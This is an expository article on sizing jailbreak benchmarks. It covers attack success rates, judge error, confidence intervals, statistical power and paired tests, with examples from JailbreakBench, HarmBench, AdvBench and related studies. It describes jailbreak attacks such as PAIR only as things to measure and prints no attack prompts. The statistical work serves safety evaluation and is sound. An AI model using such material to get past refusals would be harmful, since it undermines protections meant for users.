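# Choosing the size of a jailbreak benchmark

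## What a jailbreak benchmark counts, and how large existing ones are

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers measure how often jailbreaks work by testing them on a fixed list of harmful requests, called a jailbreak benchmark, which usually comes with code for running it. Each request is called a behavior, and the simplest measure of a benchmark's size is its number of behaviors. Most benchmarks in common use have between 50 and about 500 behaviors, and a few collections of prompts are far larger.

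A small list is easy to run in full, so other groups can repeat the work, but its results are noisy. A longer list reduces the noise but takes more resources to run, and people who adopt it often run only part of it. Papers use "size" for at least five different quantities, so anyone who has to pick a size, or judge a result from a list that someone else picked, first needs to know which quantity is meant.

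### From a behavior to a success rate

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define an evaluation in terms of a goal, a prompt, a response and a judge. Their scheme runs like this:

1. The evaluator takes one behavior from the list, in the form of a plain request.
2. An attack turns the behavior into one or more inputs meant to get past refusal. For choosing a size, an attack is just something that costs queries and yields successes.
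3. The target model, meaning the model under test, receives an input and returns a response.
4. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, reads the response next to the original behavior and records whether the attack succeeded.
5. After the last behavior, the evaluator divides the successes by the number of trials. The result is the attack success rate, or ASR.

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The benchmark has 20 behaviors, each a request to name the culprit in a different novel. An attack rewrites every request in three ways, which makes 60 attempts. The judge finds the culprit's name in 12 responses, which cover 7 of the novels. The ASR is 20% per attempt (12 of 60) and 35% per behavior (7 of 20). Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret an ASR unless the paper states which unit it uses.

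Chao and colleagues also store the prompts, responses and verdicts of each run. Another group can use these records, called artifacts, to check a verdict or replay a prompt without repeating the attack.

The judge also introduces error, which adding behaviors to the benchmark does not fix. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the same classifier judge saved outputs from one attack twice, once beside the original request and once beside the attack's rewritten version. The classifier marked 3% to 18% of the outputs as harmful when they appeared with the original request, and 83% to 94% when they appeared with the rewritten one. Adding behaviors would have made both figures more precise without resolving the contradiction between them.

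### Five counts that go by the name of size

The number of prompts sent to a model can be much larger than the number of behaviors in the benchmark, because many attacks try again after a refusal. When Chao and colleagues ran an attack called PAIR against Llama-2, an open model from Meta, it used an average of 88 queries per behavior, or about 8,800 for all 100 behaviors, and succeeded on none of them. The sample size for that 0% success rate is 100, because nearly all of the queries were further tries at requests the model had already declined. Using 8,800 as the sample size would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

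Then there is the number of responses per prompt. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. An evaluator who draws several responses can average the verdicts, which steadies the estimate. Or the evaluator can count a behavior as broken if any response was harmful, and that measures something else. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, write the second quantity as

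$$\Pi_k = 1 - \mathbb{E}[P^k],$$

where $P$ is the chance that a given prompt gets a safe response, $k$ is the number of responses, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over a population of prompts. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful response. Then $\Pi_1$ is 10% and $\Pi_{10}$ is about 65%. Now suppose instead that half the prompts have a 20% chance and the other half never fail. $\Pi_1$ is still 10%, but $\Pi_{10}$ is only about 45%. So two groups can run the same 100 behaviors, agree on the ASR at one response each, and disagree widely at ten, without either having made a mistake.

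The last two counts are attack settings and target models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because it reports all of the counts separately. The study used 70 harmful questions, 12 attack settings (one of which sends the question unaltered) and 59 small models, and ran every combination five times. That gives 49,560 combinations of question, attack and model per run, and 247,800 over the five runs, all based on the same 70 questions.

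Hong and colleagues also produced many outputs from a small set of requests. They tested six models available only through a provider's interface, each under 17 attack settings and 6 defense settings, and five models they ran themselves, each under 21 attack settings and 10 defense settings. These counts include "no attack" and "no defense" as settings. That makes 612 plus 1,050, or 1,662 combinations. With 100 requests for each combination, they collected 166,200 outputs, which three judges scored. A single badly worded request would therefore affect 1,662 outputs.

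None of this makes large products useless. Many models and attacks are exactly what a study needs if it compares models and attacks. HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has four times as many text behaviors as JailbreakBench, but the bigger gap between the two lies elsewhere: by Wang and colleagues' count its creators ran 18 attacks on 33 models, against four attacks on four models for JailbreakBench. (Hong and colleagues count 32 models for HarmBench, a reminder that even these tallies depend on who does them.)

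### The sizes of existing sets

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is the oldest of the widely used lists. Its 50-behavior subset comes from the paper that introduced PAIR, first circulated the same year. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench followed in 2024. Much of the work on StrongREJECT and the later GuidedBench went into grading the answers, so both have more detailed scoring than AdvBench.

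| Set | Year | Size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench subset | 2023 | 50 | Behaviors selected from AdvBench |
| JBB-Behaviors (the list in JailbreakBench) | 2024 | 100 | Behaviors; a separate list of 100 benign requests tests for needless refusals |
| GuidedBench | 2025 | 200 | Behaviors, in the form of harmful questions |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | Behaviors, in the form of forbidden prompts |
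| HarmBench, text part | 2024 | 400 | Text behaviors; the original total was 510, including 110 that come with an image |
| HarmBench, standard subset | 2024 | 200 | Text behaviors without the copyright requests and those that need added context |
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Behaviors |
| CySecBench | 2025 | 12,662 | Prompts about cyberattacks, before any attack has rewritten them |
| JAILBREAKDB | 2025 | 445,752 | Pairs of system and user prompts that carry out jailbreaks |

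The last row is not comparable with the others, such as the 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors, because it counts attack prompts. Hong and colleagues gathered JAILBREAKDB's 445,752 prompts from 48 sources, and the same behavior can appear in many of them, disguised in different ways. For their own main test, they used 100 requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third benchmark, AIR-Bench, instead of JAILBREAKDB.

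JBB-Behaviors has 100 behaviors, ten in each of ten categories of misuse that Chao and colleagues chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 of the behaviors themselves and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from a competition set that later became part of HarmBench. In an appendix, they explain that they kept to 100 representative behaviors "to enable faster evaluation of new attacks and defenses", which fits their wider aim of a cheap pipeline that needs no local graphics processors. Wang and colleagues give similar reasons for using 70 questions, five for each of 14 risk categories. They say that with so many models and attacks to run, a moderate list balances efficiency and coverage. Neither group gives precision as a reason for its choice of size.

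Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025), in *CySecBench*, argue instead that a larger set makes an evaluation more reliable, because outliers and random variation weigh less. They point out that their set is about 24 times as large as AdvBench. They are right about noise, but their own experiment gives the argument less support because it used only part of the set. They ran the first 100 prompts in each of ten categories according to the text, or 50 in each according to the caption of the results table. The result therefore rests on either 1,000 or 500 prompts, less than a tenth of the full set in both cases. They also publish ready-made samples of 500, 2,000 and 6,000 prompts, which suggests that they expect others to use only part of the set too. Many of the 12,662 prompts are probably closely related, since a language model wrote up to 50 for each of 657 cybersecurity terms.

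When a paper is unclear about its denominator, readers can sometimes infer it from the ASR. With 50 behaviors and one verdict each, every possible ASR is a multiple of 2%. Wahréus and colleagues report an ASR of 0.96% for Claude on AdvBench, which is 5 out of 520, so they evidently ran the full list for that result.

Researchers still use these lists, although the models first tested on them are long out of date. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the 50-behavior subset of AdvBench for its main experiments and JailbreakBench as a check. Halder and colleagues use AdvBench and HarmBench. Hong and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, test models as recent as GPT-5.2 on requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Someone choosing a size today is therefore often choosing among lists from 2023 and 2024, or cutting one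 of them down.

### Noise, intervals and power

If many people each tossed a fair coin 100 times, few would get exactly 50 heads, but about 96% would get between 40 and 60. With 400 tosses each, about the same share would get between 45% and 55% heads. The difference between the observed rate and the true rate is called sampling error. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

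Someone who does not know a coin's true rate of heads has to estimate it from the tosses. After 69 heads in 100, a standard calculation gives a range of about 59% to 77% for the true rate. This is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the 100 tosses were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the true rate.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Suppose one coin lands heads half the time and another 60% of the time. If you toss each 100 times and apply the usual test, you have less than a one in three chance of detecting that they differ. With 400 tosses each, the chance is about 80%. Power also depends on how big a difference you want to detect. The formulas are given with the comparison of two attacks or models.

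The 69 is the ASR that Chao and colleagues report for PAIR against Vicuna, another open model, on their 100 behaviors. Whether the interval from 59% to 77% applies to it depends on what corresponds to a toss in a jailbreak benchmark.

### Two readings of the same percentage

The 69% can describe this list alone. The 100 behaviors are then fixed, and only the model's responses to them could change if the test were repeated. The figure can also be an estimate for the wider class of harmful requests that the list represents. In that case the choice of behaviors is also a source of error, because another team working from the same ten categories would have written a different 100.

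The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the attack succeeds on behavior $i$ in a fresh response, and let the evaluator average over $n$ behaviors with $m$ responses to each. If the list is fixed, the variance of the measured ASR is

$$\frac{1}{nm}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where the bar means the average over the list. If the behaviors are an independent random sample from a wider class, it is

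$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nm}.$$

The new term, $\mathrm{Var}(p)/n$, arises because some behaviors are much easier to get answered than others, and a list may happen to contain more or fewer of the easy ones. The term does not depend on $m$, so extra responses leave it unchanged and only adding behaviors reduces it.

In an invented example, an attack always succeeds on 30 of a list's 100 behaviors, never on 60, and half the time on the other 10, so the expected ASR is 35%. With one response per behavior, the 95% margin is about ±3 points for the ASR on this fixed list and about ±9.3 points for the ASR on the wider class of behaviors. Ten responses per behavior reduce these margins to about ±1 and ±8.9 points. Using 400 behaviors with the same mix and one response each would reduce the margin for the wider class to ±4.7 points.

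In the extreme case, the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Every $p_i$ is then 0 or 1, and for stored prompts the fixed-list error is zero whether the list has 50 behaviors or 5,000. This consistency doesn't change the wider-class error. At an ASR near 50%, where that error is largest, the margin is about ±14 points for 50 behaviors, ±10 for 100, ±7 for 200, ±5 for 400 and ±4 for AdvBench's 520. The same formula gives less than ±1 point for all of CySecBench if its prompts were independent draws, which is doubtful given that they came from 657 starting terms.

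Published results are consistent with this. Chao and colleagues set their models to respond deterministically, and found that running stored prompts through a hosting company instead of on a local machine changed the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points. (Rerunning an attack from scratch can change it more, since some attacks search partly at random.) Changing the behaviors can matter far more. PAIR's ASR against Vicuna is 69% overall, but 58% on the 55 newly written behaviors, 83% on the 18 from AdvBench and 81% on the 27 from the competition set. This is one of the larger gaps in their results, and the groups are small. Another attack on the same model scored 80%, 83% and 78% on these groups. Chao and colleagues call the rates relatively consistent and attribute the differences to the uneven mix of categories, which is probably right. But a list written by someone else should be expected to have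 a different mix of categories.

The success rates from Wahréus and colleagues vary even more. Their attack reached 88.4% against Gemini on the CySecBench sample and 50.0% on AdvBench. The rates were 65.4% and 52.5% for ChatGPT, and 17.4% and just under 1% for Claude. The choice of requests doesn't explain all of the difference, because they also adapted the attack's wording for AdvBench, and their judge required working code for a top score on cybersecurity topics. Even so, a single success rate for the attack against Gemini would be hard to defend.

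Recent studies often treat randomness in the model's responses with more care than error from the choice of requests. Park and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero to remove the random choice of words. Their most striking result is that ASR on Llama-2 rises from 2% to 58% when only the system prompt changes, which on 50 behaviors means from 1 success to 29. This result should be repeatable almost exactly on those 50 requests, but setting the temperature to zero does not reduce the uncertainty about how large the rise would be on other requests. Wang and colleagues address both kinds of error. They use five runs to account for leftover randomness in the responses, and they test their models on the unaltered requests of five further datasets to see whether the results depend on the choice of requests. They report consistent results, though this check covers only direct requests and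 none of the real attacks.

Hong and colleagues compute their intervals with the bootstrap, which treats their 100 requests as a sample from a wider class. They draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recompute the result. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They keep the models and attacks fixed, so the interval measures how much the result might depend on the particular requests, not how it might change with other models. For one defense, they find that ASR falls by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.2. This interval is very narrow for 100 requests because they compare defended and undefended outputs on the same requests and average over many pairs of model and attack.

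The calculation behind any interval of this sort treats the list as a random sample of the class, but benchmark builders don't choose harmful requests at random. Hong and colleagues picked 50 requests that models tended to answer even without an attack, to challenge defenses, and 50 that models tended to refuse, to challenge attacks. This design is sensible for their purpose, but it means their ASRs describe only the wider class of requests chosen half and half in this way. Adding a thousand more requests chosen the same way would make the estimate for that mixture more precise, but wouldn't bring the mixture any closer to what users actually send.

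## Calculate the size needed to compare two attacks or models

Most people who run a jailbreak benchmark want to compare a new attack with an older one, a model before and after safety training, or two defenses when they can deploy only one. The calculation starts with the smallest difference that would change their decision, which they have to judge for themselves because no formula gives it. Suppose a developer has a filter that slows down every reply. She would accept the delay if the filter lowered the attack success rate by 10 points, but not if it lowered it by 3. Her benchmark has to be large enough to detect a 10-point drop, but she doesn't need the much longer list of prompts that would detect a 3-point drop.

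A design's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that it detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The required size is the number of behaviors at which this equals the difference that matters. A pilot run is a poor basis for choosing that difference, because people tend to follow up the pilots that came out well, and a small pilot that came out well has probably overstated the difference.

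The calculations below assume that the behaviors on the list were sampled independently and at random from a wider class of requests. A near-duplicate adds less information than an independently sampled behavior, so a list with many near-duplicates has to be longer than the formulas suggest.

### The margin around a single success rate

With one verdict per behavior and a true success rate $p$, the typical sampling error of the measured ASR, called its standard error, is

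$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this. At $p = 0.5$, the margin is 9.8 points for 100 behaviors, 4.9 for 400 and 4.3 for AdvBench's 520, which are more exact values for the margins quoted earlier. For 10,000 behaviors, it is 1.0 point. A margin of ±5 points takes about 384 behaviors, and ±2.5 takes four times as many, about 1,540.

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks toward either end, so low success rates have narrower margins in percentage points. At 10%, 100 behaviors give ±5.9 points. The formula is unreliable very close to 0% or 100%. It gives an attack that fails on all 100 behaviors a margin of exactly zero, even though the true success rate could be above 0%, so a run without any successes needs its own calculation. For Park and colleagues' starting point on Llama-2, 1 success in 50, the formula gives an interval from −1.9% to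 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested this interval and others on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. Most of the shortfall at this size occurs when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. By direct calculation, the standard interval for 100 behaviors contains the true rate about 94% of the time when that rate is 50%, but only about 87% of the time when it is 2%.

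They recommend the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ and a measured rate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 1 success in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5% and the Bayesian one from 0.5% to 10.4%. A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, never covers less often than it promises, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. All of these take one line of code, so there isn't much excuse for the standard formula on a list of 50 or 100 behaviors with an ASR near either end.

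### Two attacks on separate sets of behaviors

Now suppose two attacks with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each run on their own sample of $n$ behaviors. The errors of the two measurements are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is $\delta$, the observed gaps scatter around $\delta$, and 80% of them land above $\delta - 0.84\,\mathrm{SE}$. For 80% power, that point has to lie at the test's threshold, so $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}$. Solving for $n$ gives

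$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{\delta^2},$$

where the squared sum is about 7.85. To tell 50% from 70%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 and $\delta^2$ is 0.04, so each attack needs about 90 behaviors. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 each, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

Near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is roughly twice the margin of error of a single ASR, because both measurements have errors and because 80% power requires the true difference to be somewhat larger than the threshold for significance. With 100 behaviors, the margin at 50% is just under 10 points, but the minimum detectable difference is about 19 points, so a 10-point gap is too small to detect reliably.

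Low rates narrow the margins but make comparisons harder, because even halving a low rate changes it by very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) simulates a fall in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% and finds 22.6% power with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. These figures are consistent with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would have about 15% power with 520 prompts. For 80% power in a two-sided test, each model needs 4,670 prompts, which matches the result of the formula above. For a fall from 8% to 4%, the formula gives about 550 prompts per model.

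The unpaired formula applies when two groups ran different lists, or different random parts of the same list. It needs only the two success rates and sample sizes, so a reader can apply it to results from two papers, as long as the judge, the attack budget and the class of requests match.

### Two attacks on the same behaviors

Usually, though, evaluators run both attacks on the same list. They can then compare the attacks behavior by behavior, which is called a paired comparison and nearly always needs a smaller list. Here is an invented result for 100 behaviors:

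| | Attack B succeeds | Attack B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack A succeeds** | 45 | 15 |
| **Attack A fails** | 5 | 35 |

A has an ASR of 60% and B has an ASR of 50%. Both succeeded or both failed on 80 behaviors, so the gap comes entirely from the other 20, where only A succeeded on 15 and only B on 5.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no outcomes, uses only those 20 split outcomes. If the attacks were equally strong, each split outcome would be as likely to favor A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses come out at least as uneven as 15 to 5 only 4.1% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. An evaluator who treated the same results as two separate samples would get about 16% and report no significant difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses this exact, coin-toss form of the test and explains that pairing increases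 power by controlling for how difficult each item is.

The size calculation needs one new quantity, the share $d$ of behaviors on which the outcomes split. Score each behavior +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap $\delta$. Their variance is $d - \delta^2$, or simply $d$ if there is no true gap. The threshold of the test depends on the variance without a gap and the scatter of results on the variance with one, so

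$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\bigr)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 10-point gap with 20% split outcomes, this gives about 155 behaviors. The unpaired design needs 385 for each attack to compare success rates of 50% and 60%.

How much pairing saves depends on $d$. If B succeeds only where A also does, the outcomes differ on 10% of behaviors, the minimum for a 10-point gap, and about 76 behaviors are enough. If the two attacks succeed on unrelated behaviors, with rates of 50% and 60%, the outcomes differ on half of the behaviors and about 390 are needed, so pairing saves nothing. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, likewise describes how power rises with the size of the test set, the true difference and the share of items on which the two models agree.

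Evaluators rarely know $d$ in advance. Stored artifacts from earlier runs on the same list are a good source if they include a verdict for each behavior. A pilot can also provide an estimate, but it may be imprecise. If the two attacks or models get different verdicts on 10 of 50 behaviors in the pilot, the Wilson interval for $d$ runs from about 11% to 33%, and the required size for a 10-point gap could be anywhere from about 85 to 260. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

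The table below gives the minimum detectable difference, in points, for several list sizes. The unpaired column assumes that one attack has an ASR of 50% and the other has a higher ASR.

| Behaviors | 95% margin of one ASR at 50% | Unpaired | Paired, 10% split | Paired, 20% split | Paired, 30% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 26.0 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
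| 200 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 520 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The paired entries for the shortest lists are somewhat optimistic, because the formula is an approximation that needs a fair number of split outcomes. With five or fewer, the exact test can't reach the 5% level, since even five out of five in the same direction gives 6.25%. This limits comparisons within categories. JBB-Behaviors has ten behaviors in each category, so two attacks would have to differ on at least six of them, all in the same direction, for the difference in that category to be significant.

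A smaller $d$ makes a given gap easier to detect, but the gap can still be too small for the test set, as two studies from other fields show. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, compares variants that disagree on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the items. In those comparisons, a gain of 3.0 points is stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that disagree more often. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so the smallest difference it can resolve at a stricter 1% significance level is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 items. With so few, the smallest resolvable gap is 34 points for systems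 that disagree on a quarter of them.

A minimum detectable difference is a planning figure, and a smaller observed gap can still be significant. In the invented example, 100 behaviors with 20% split outcomes have a minimum detectable difference of 12.4 points, yet the observed 10-point gap was significant. If the true gap is 10 points, a design of that size would detect it only about 60% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* describes differences below the threshold as "more often missed than found", which is true at least for differences well below it.

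Benchmark builders could do much of this calculation for their users. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, reports a minimum detectable difference for each dataset, averaged over pairs of nine models. The values range from 0.008 to 0.087 on the datasets' scoring scales. A jailbreak benchmark with published artifacts could report minimum detectable differences for its attacks.

Ranking several attacks takes more behaviors than comparing two. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally strong, you would still expect two or three false differences from testing each pair at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, it replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.26 and raises the requirement from 155 behaviors to about 333. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests language models for biases they don't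 mention, combines this correction with McNemar's test. Its final stage used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and detected effects of 1.5 to 6 points. It reports the size of each effect with an Agresti-Caffo interval, which adds a few imaginary observations to each sample before computing the gap. These intervals are a sensible choice for unpaired comparisons where one rate is close to 0% or 100%.

### The general formula

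McNemar's test covers one yes/no verdict per behavior. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also handles graded scores and repeated responses. It writes the score of model A on question $i$ as $x_{A,i} + \epsilon_{A,i}$, where $x_{A,i}$ is the model's average score on that question and $\epsilon_{A,i}$ is the random deviation of a particular response's score from that average. In a jailbreak test, $x_{A,i}$ is the success probability $p_i$ from earlier.

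If the two models' scores come from separate samples, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, divided by $n$. If the scores come from the same questions, pairing them subtracts $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$ from that variance. The covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to score well on the same questions, which Miller expects even for unrelated models. He therefore calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, and recommends reporting the paired gap, its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

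For planning, he obtains

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of $x_A - x_B$ across questions, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of the random parts, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of responses per question. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With one yes/no verdict per behavior, the numerator is $d - \delta^2$. For a 10-point gap and 20% split outcomes, Miller's formula gives 149 behaviors instead of 155 because it uses the same variance with and without a true gap.

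In his main example, he assumes a 3-point gap, no randomness in the responses, average scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. He calculates that this requires 969 questions and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. He seems to have made an arithmetic slip in setting $\omega^2$ at 1/9. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727. The advice to have 1,000 questions depends much more on the choice of a 3-point gap than on this slip. With a 10-point gap, the corrected example needs only about 65 questions.

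The formula also shows when repeated responses help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and noisy yes/no responses, the minimum detectable difference falls from 13.2 points with one response per question to 7.5 points with ten (12.9 and 6.8 with the corrected $\omega^2$). The drop is this large because the responses are noisy. As with a single ASR, more responses help little when most of the variance is between behaviors (here, $\omega^2$).

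Park and colleagues eliminated response noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature zero. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between behaviors from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per behavior, the total variance is 1/4 either way, so lowering the temperature doesn't change the precision. With several responses per behavior, lowering the temperature makes the estimate less precise, because averaging the responses can no longer reduce the noise.

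### Are sets of 100 to 500 prompts too small?

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that commonly used safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them further, to as few as 40 or 50. For 75 successes on 150 prompts, they calculate a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They expect the real uncertainty to be larger, because the calculation leaves out randomness in the responses and differences between the test prompts and the ones that matter in practice.

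Beyer and colleagues use a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a case study. OpenAI's researchers had claimed that reasoning models like o1 refuse more harmful requests and also fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded safely to 274 and Claude to 247, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.) On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222. That gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the public datasets alone can't support the claim. They add that the original conclusion remains sound because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

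However, they treated the two models' results as separate samples, even though both models had received the same prompts. The paired result for XSTest depends on how many prompts both models refused. Claude refused 28 and o1 refused 18. If they both refused at least 13 of the same prompts, their outcomes differed on at most 20, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05. With less overlap, it doesn't. A chart of totals doesn't show the overlap, but a file with each model's verdict on each prompt would have shown it without any new queries.

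The judge had a bigger effect on their example than pairing could have. When humans checked the StrongREJECT responses, they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's as safe, and the p-value rose from 0.004 to about 0.38. By the unpaired formula, 313 prompts are just about enough to detect the 8.6-point gap that the automated judge reported. Detecting the 2-point gap between 92% and 90% would take about 3,200 prompts per model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that ASR comparisons can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between target models or attacks, even when researchers have standardized everything else.

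Differences in attack budget can also distort a comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Researchers need to use the same rule for attempts in both arms of the comparison, and check the judge on each arm, before they calculate the benchmark's size.

Beyer and colleagues want larger, high-quality datasets and want researchers to stop choosing their own subsets. Using a self-chosen subset saves those researchers money, but others then have to rerun every baseline on it to make a fair comparison. They propose that each new dataset come with a small, fixed development split for quick experiments, while the full set remains the standard for a paper's main claims. They acknowledge the risk that if reviewers start to accept results from the small split, few people will use the full set.

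They also present the opposing view, that larger sets would exclude groups with little computing power and slow down everyone else, because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt. On this view, small sets are enough when effects are large. They cite a study that convincingly showed very high success rates for its attacks on 50 prompts, and work in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely approximated models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with over 15,000 questions.

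The formulas confirm the point about large effects: telling a 30% success rate from a 70% one takes only about 21 behaviors per attack, even without pairing. The MMLU result is weaker support, since it concerns ordinary questions, and attacks may change which items are easy. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the differences people want to detect. Fifty behaviors can be enough for a paper that introduces the first attack to break a model, but a paper that claims to beat the best existing attack by 5 points needs more, and possibly more than 500 if the two attacks succeed on different behaviors.

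### A defense of 200 cases

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use statistics to justify the size of their benchmark, *GuidedBench*, which is unusual. They drew 1,000 samples of their results at each size from 10 to 200 cases and calculated the width of the 95% interval for each attack's ASR. The average width fell steeply up to about 100 cases and more slowly after that, reaching 6.21 points at 200. They argue that gaps between attacks typically exceed 10 points, so 200 cases give over 90% power to tell attacks apart.

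With 200 behaviors, a yes/no score near 50% would have a width of about 14 points, more than twice as wide. Low success rates explain most of the difference. The ten attacks average only about 13% on the benchmark's core set, and one stays below 1%. At these rates, yes/no scores would have an average width of about 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on whether one calculates it separately for each target model or from each attack's average.

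Graded scores probably explain the rest. Huang and colleagues give every question a list of scoring points, 4.3 on average, and a response earns the share of points that it meets. Graded scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. They report that the scores above zero are spread fairly evenly. A perfectly even spread would shrink the width by about a fifth, to between 5.8 and 6.5 points, a range that includes the reported figure. Averaging each question's score over several target models before resampling would also have narrowed the intervals. They don't make clear whether they did this, but the other two explanations are sufficient.

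The power claim holds for a typical pair of attacks with a 10-point gap, but comparisons between the strongest attacks have less power. An average interval width of 6.21 points implies a standard error of about 1.6 points per attack, which makes a 10-point gap easy to detect. That average includes attacks that almost never work, whose intervals are very narrow. For an attack that scores near 30%, the same even spread of scores would give a width of about 9 points.

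The premise about typical gaps is harder to accept. Of the ten attacks' 45 pairs, only 22 differ by more than 10 points in the published averages, and the largest gap between neighbors in the ranking is about 6.5 points. Some of these averages cover two target models and others five, so even some of the larger gaps compare averages over different numbers of models. Two hundred cases can separate the strong attacks from the weak ones here, but they leave much of the exact order uncertain.

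The flattening curve isn't a reason to choose 200 cases, either. The width of any such interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a graph of this function looks flat near the end of whatever range is plotted. Going from 200 to 400 cases would narrow the intervals by 29%, just as going from 100 to 200 did. Whether another 200 cases are worth adding depends on whether someone needs to detect gaps of 5 points.

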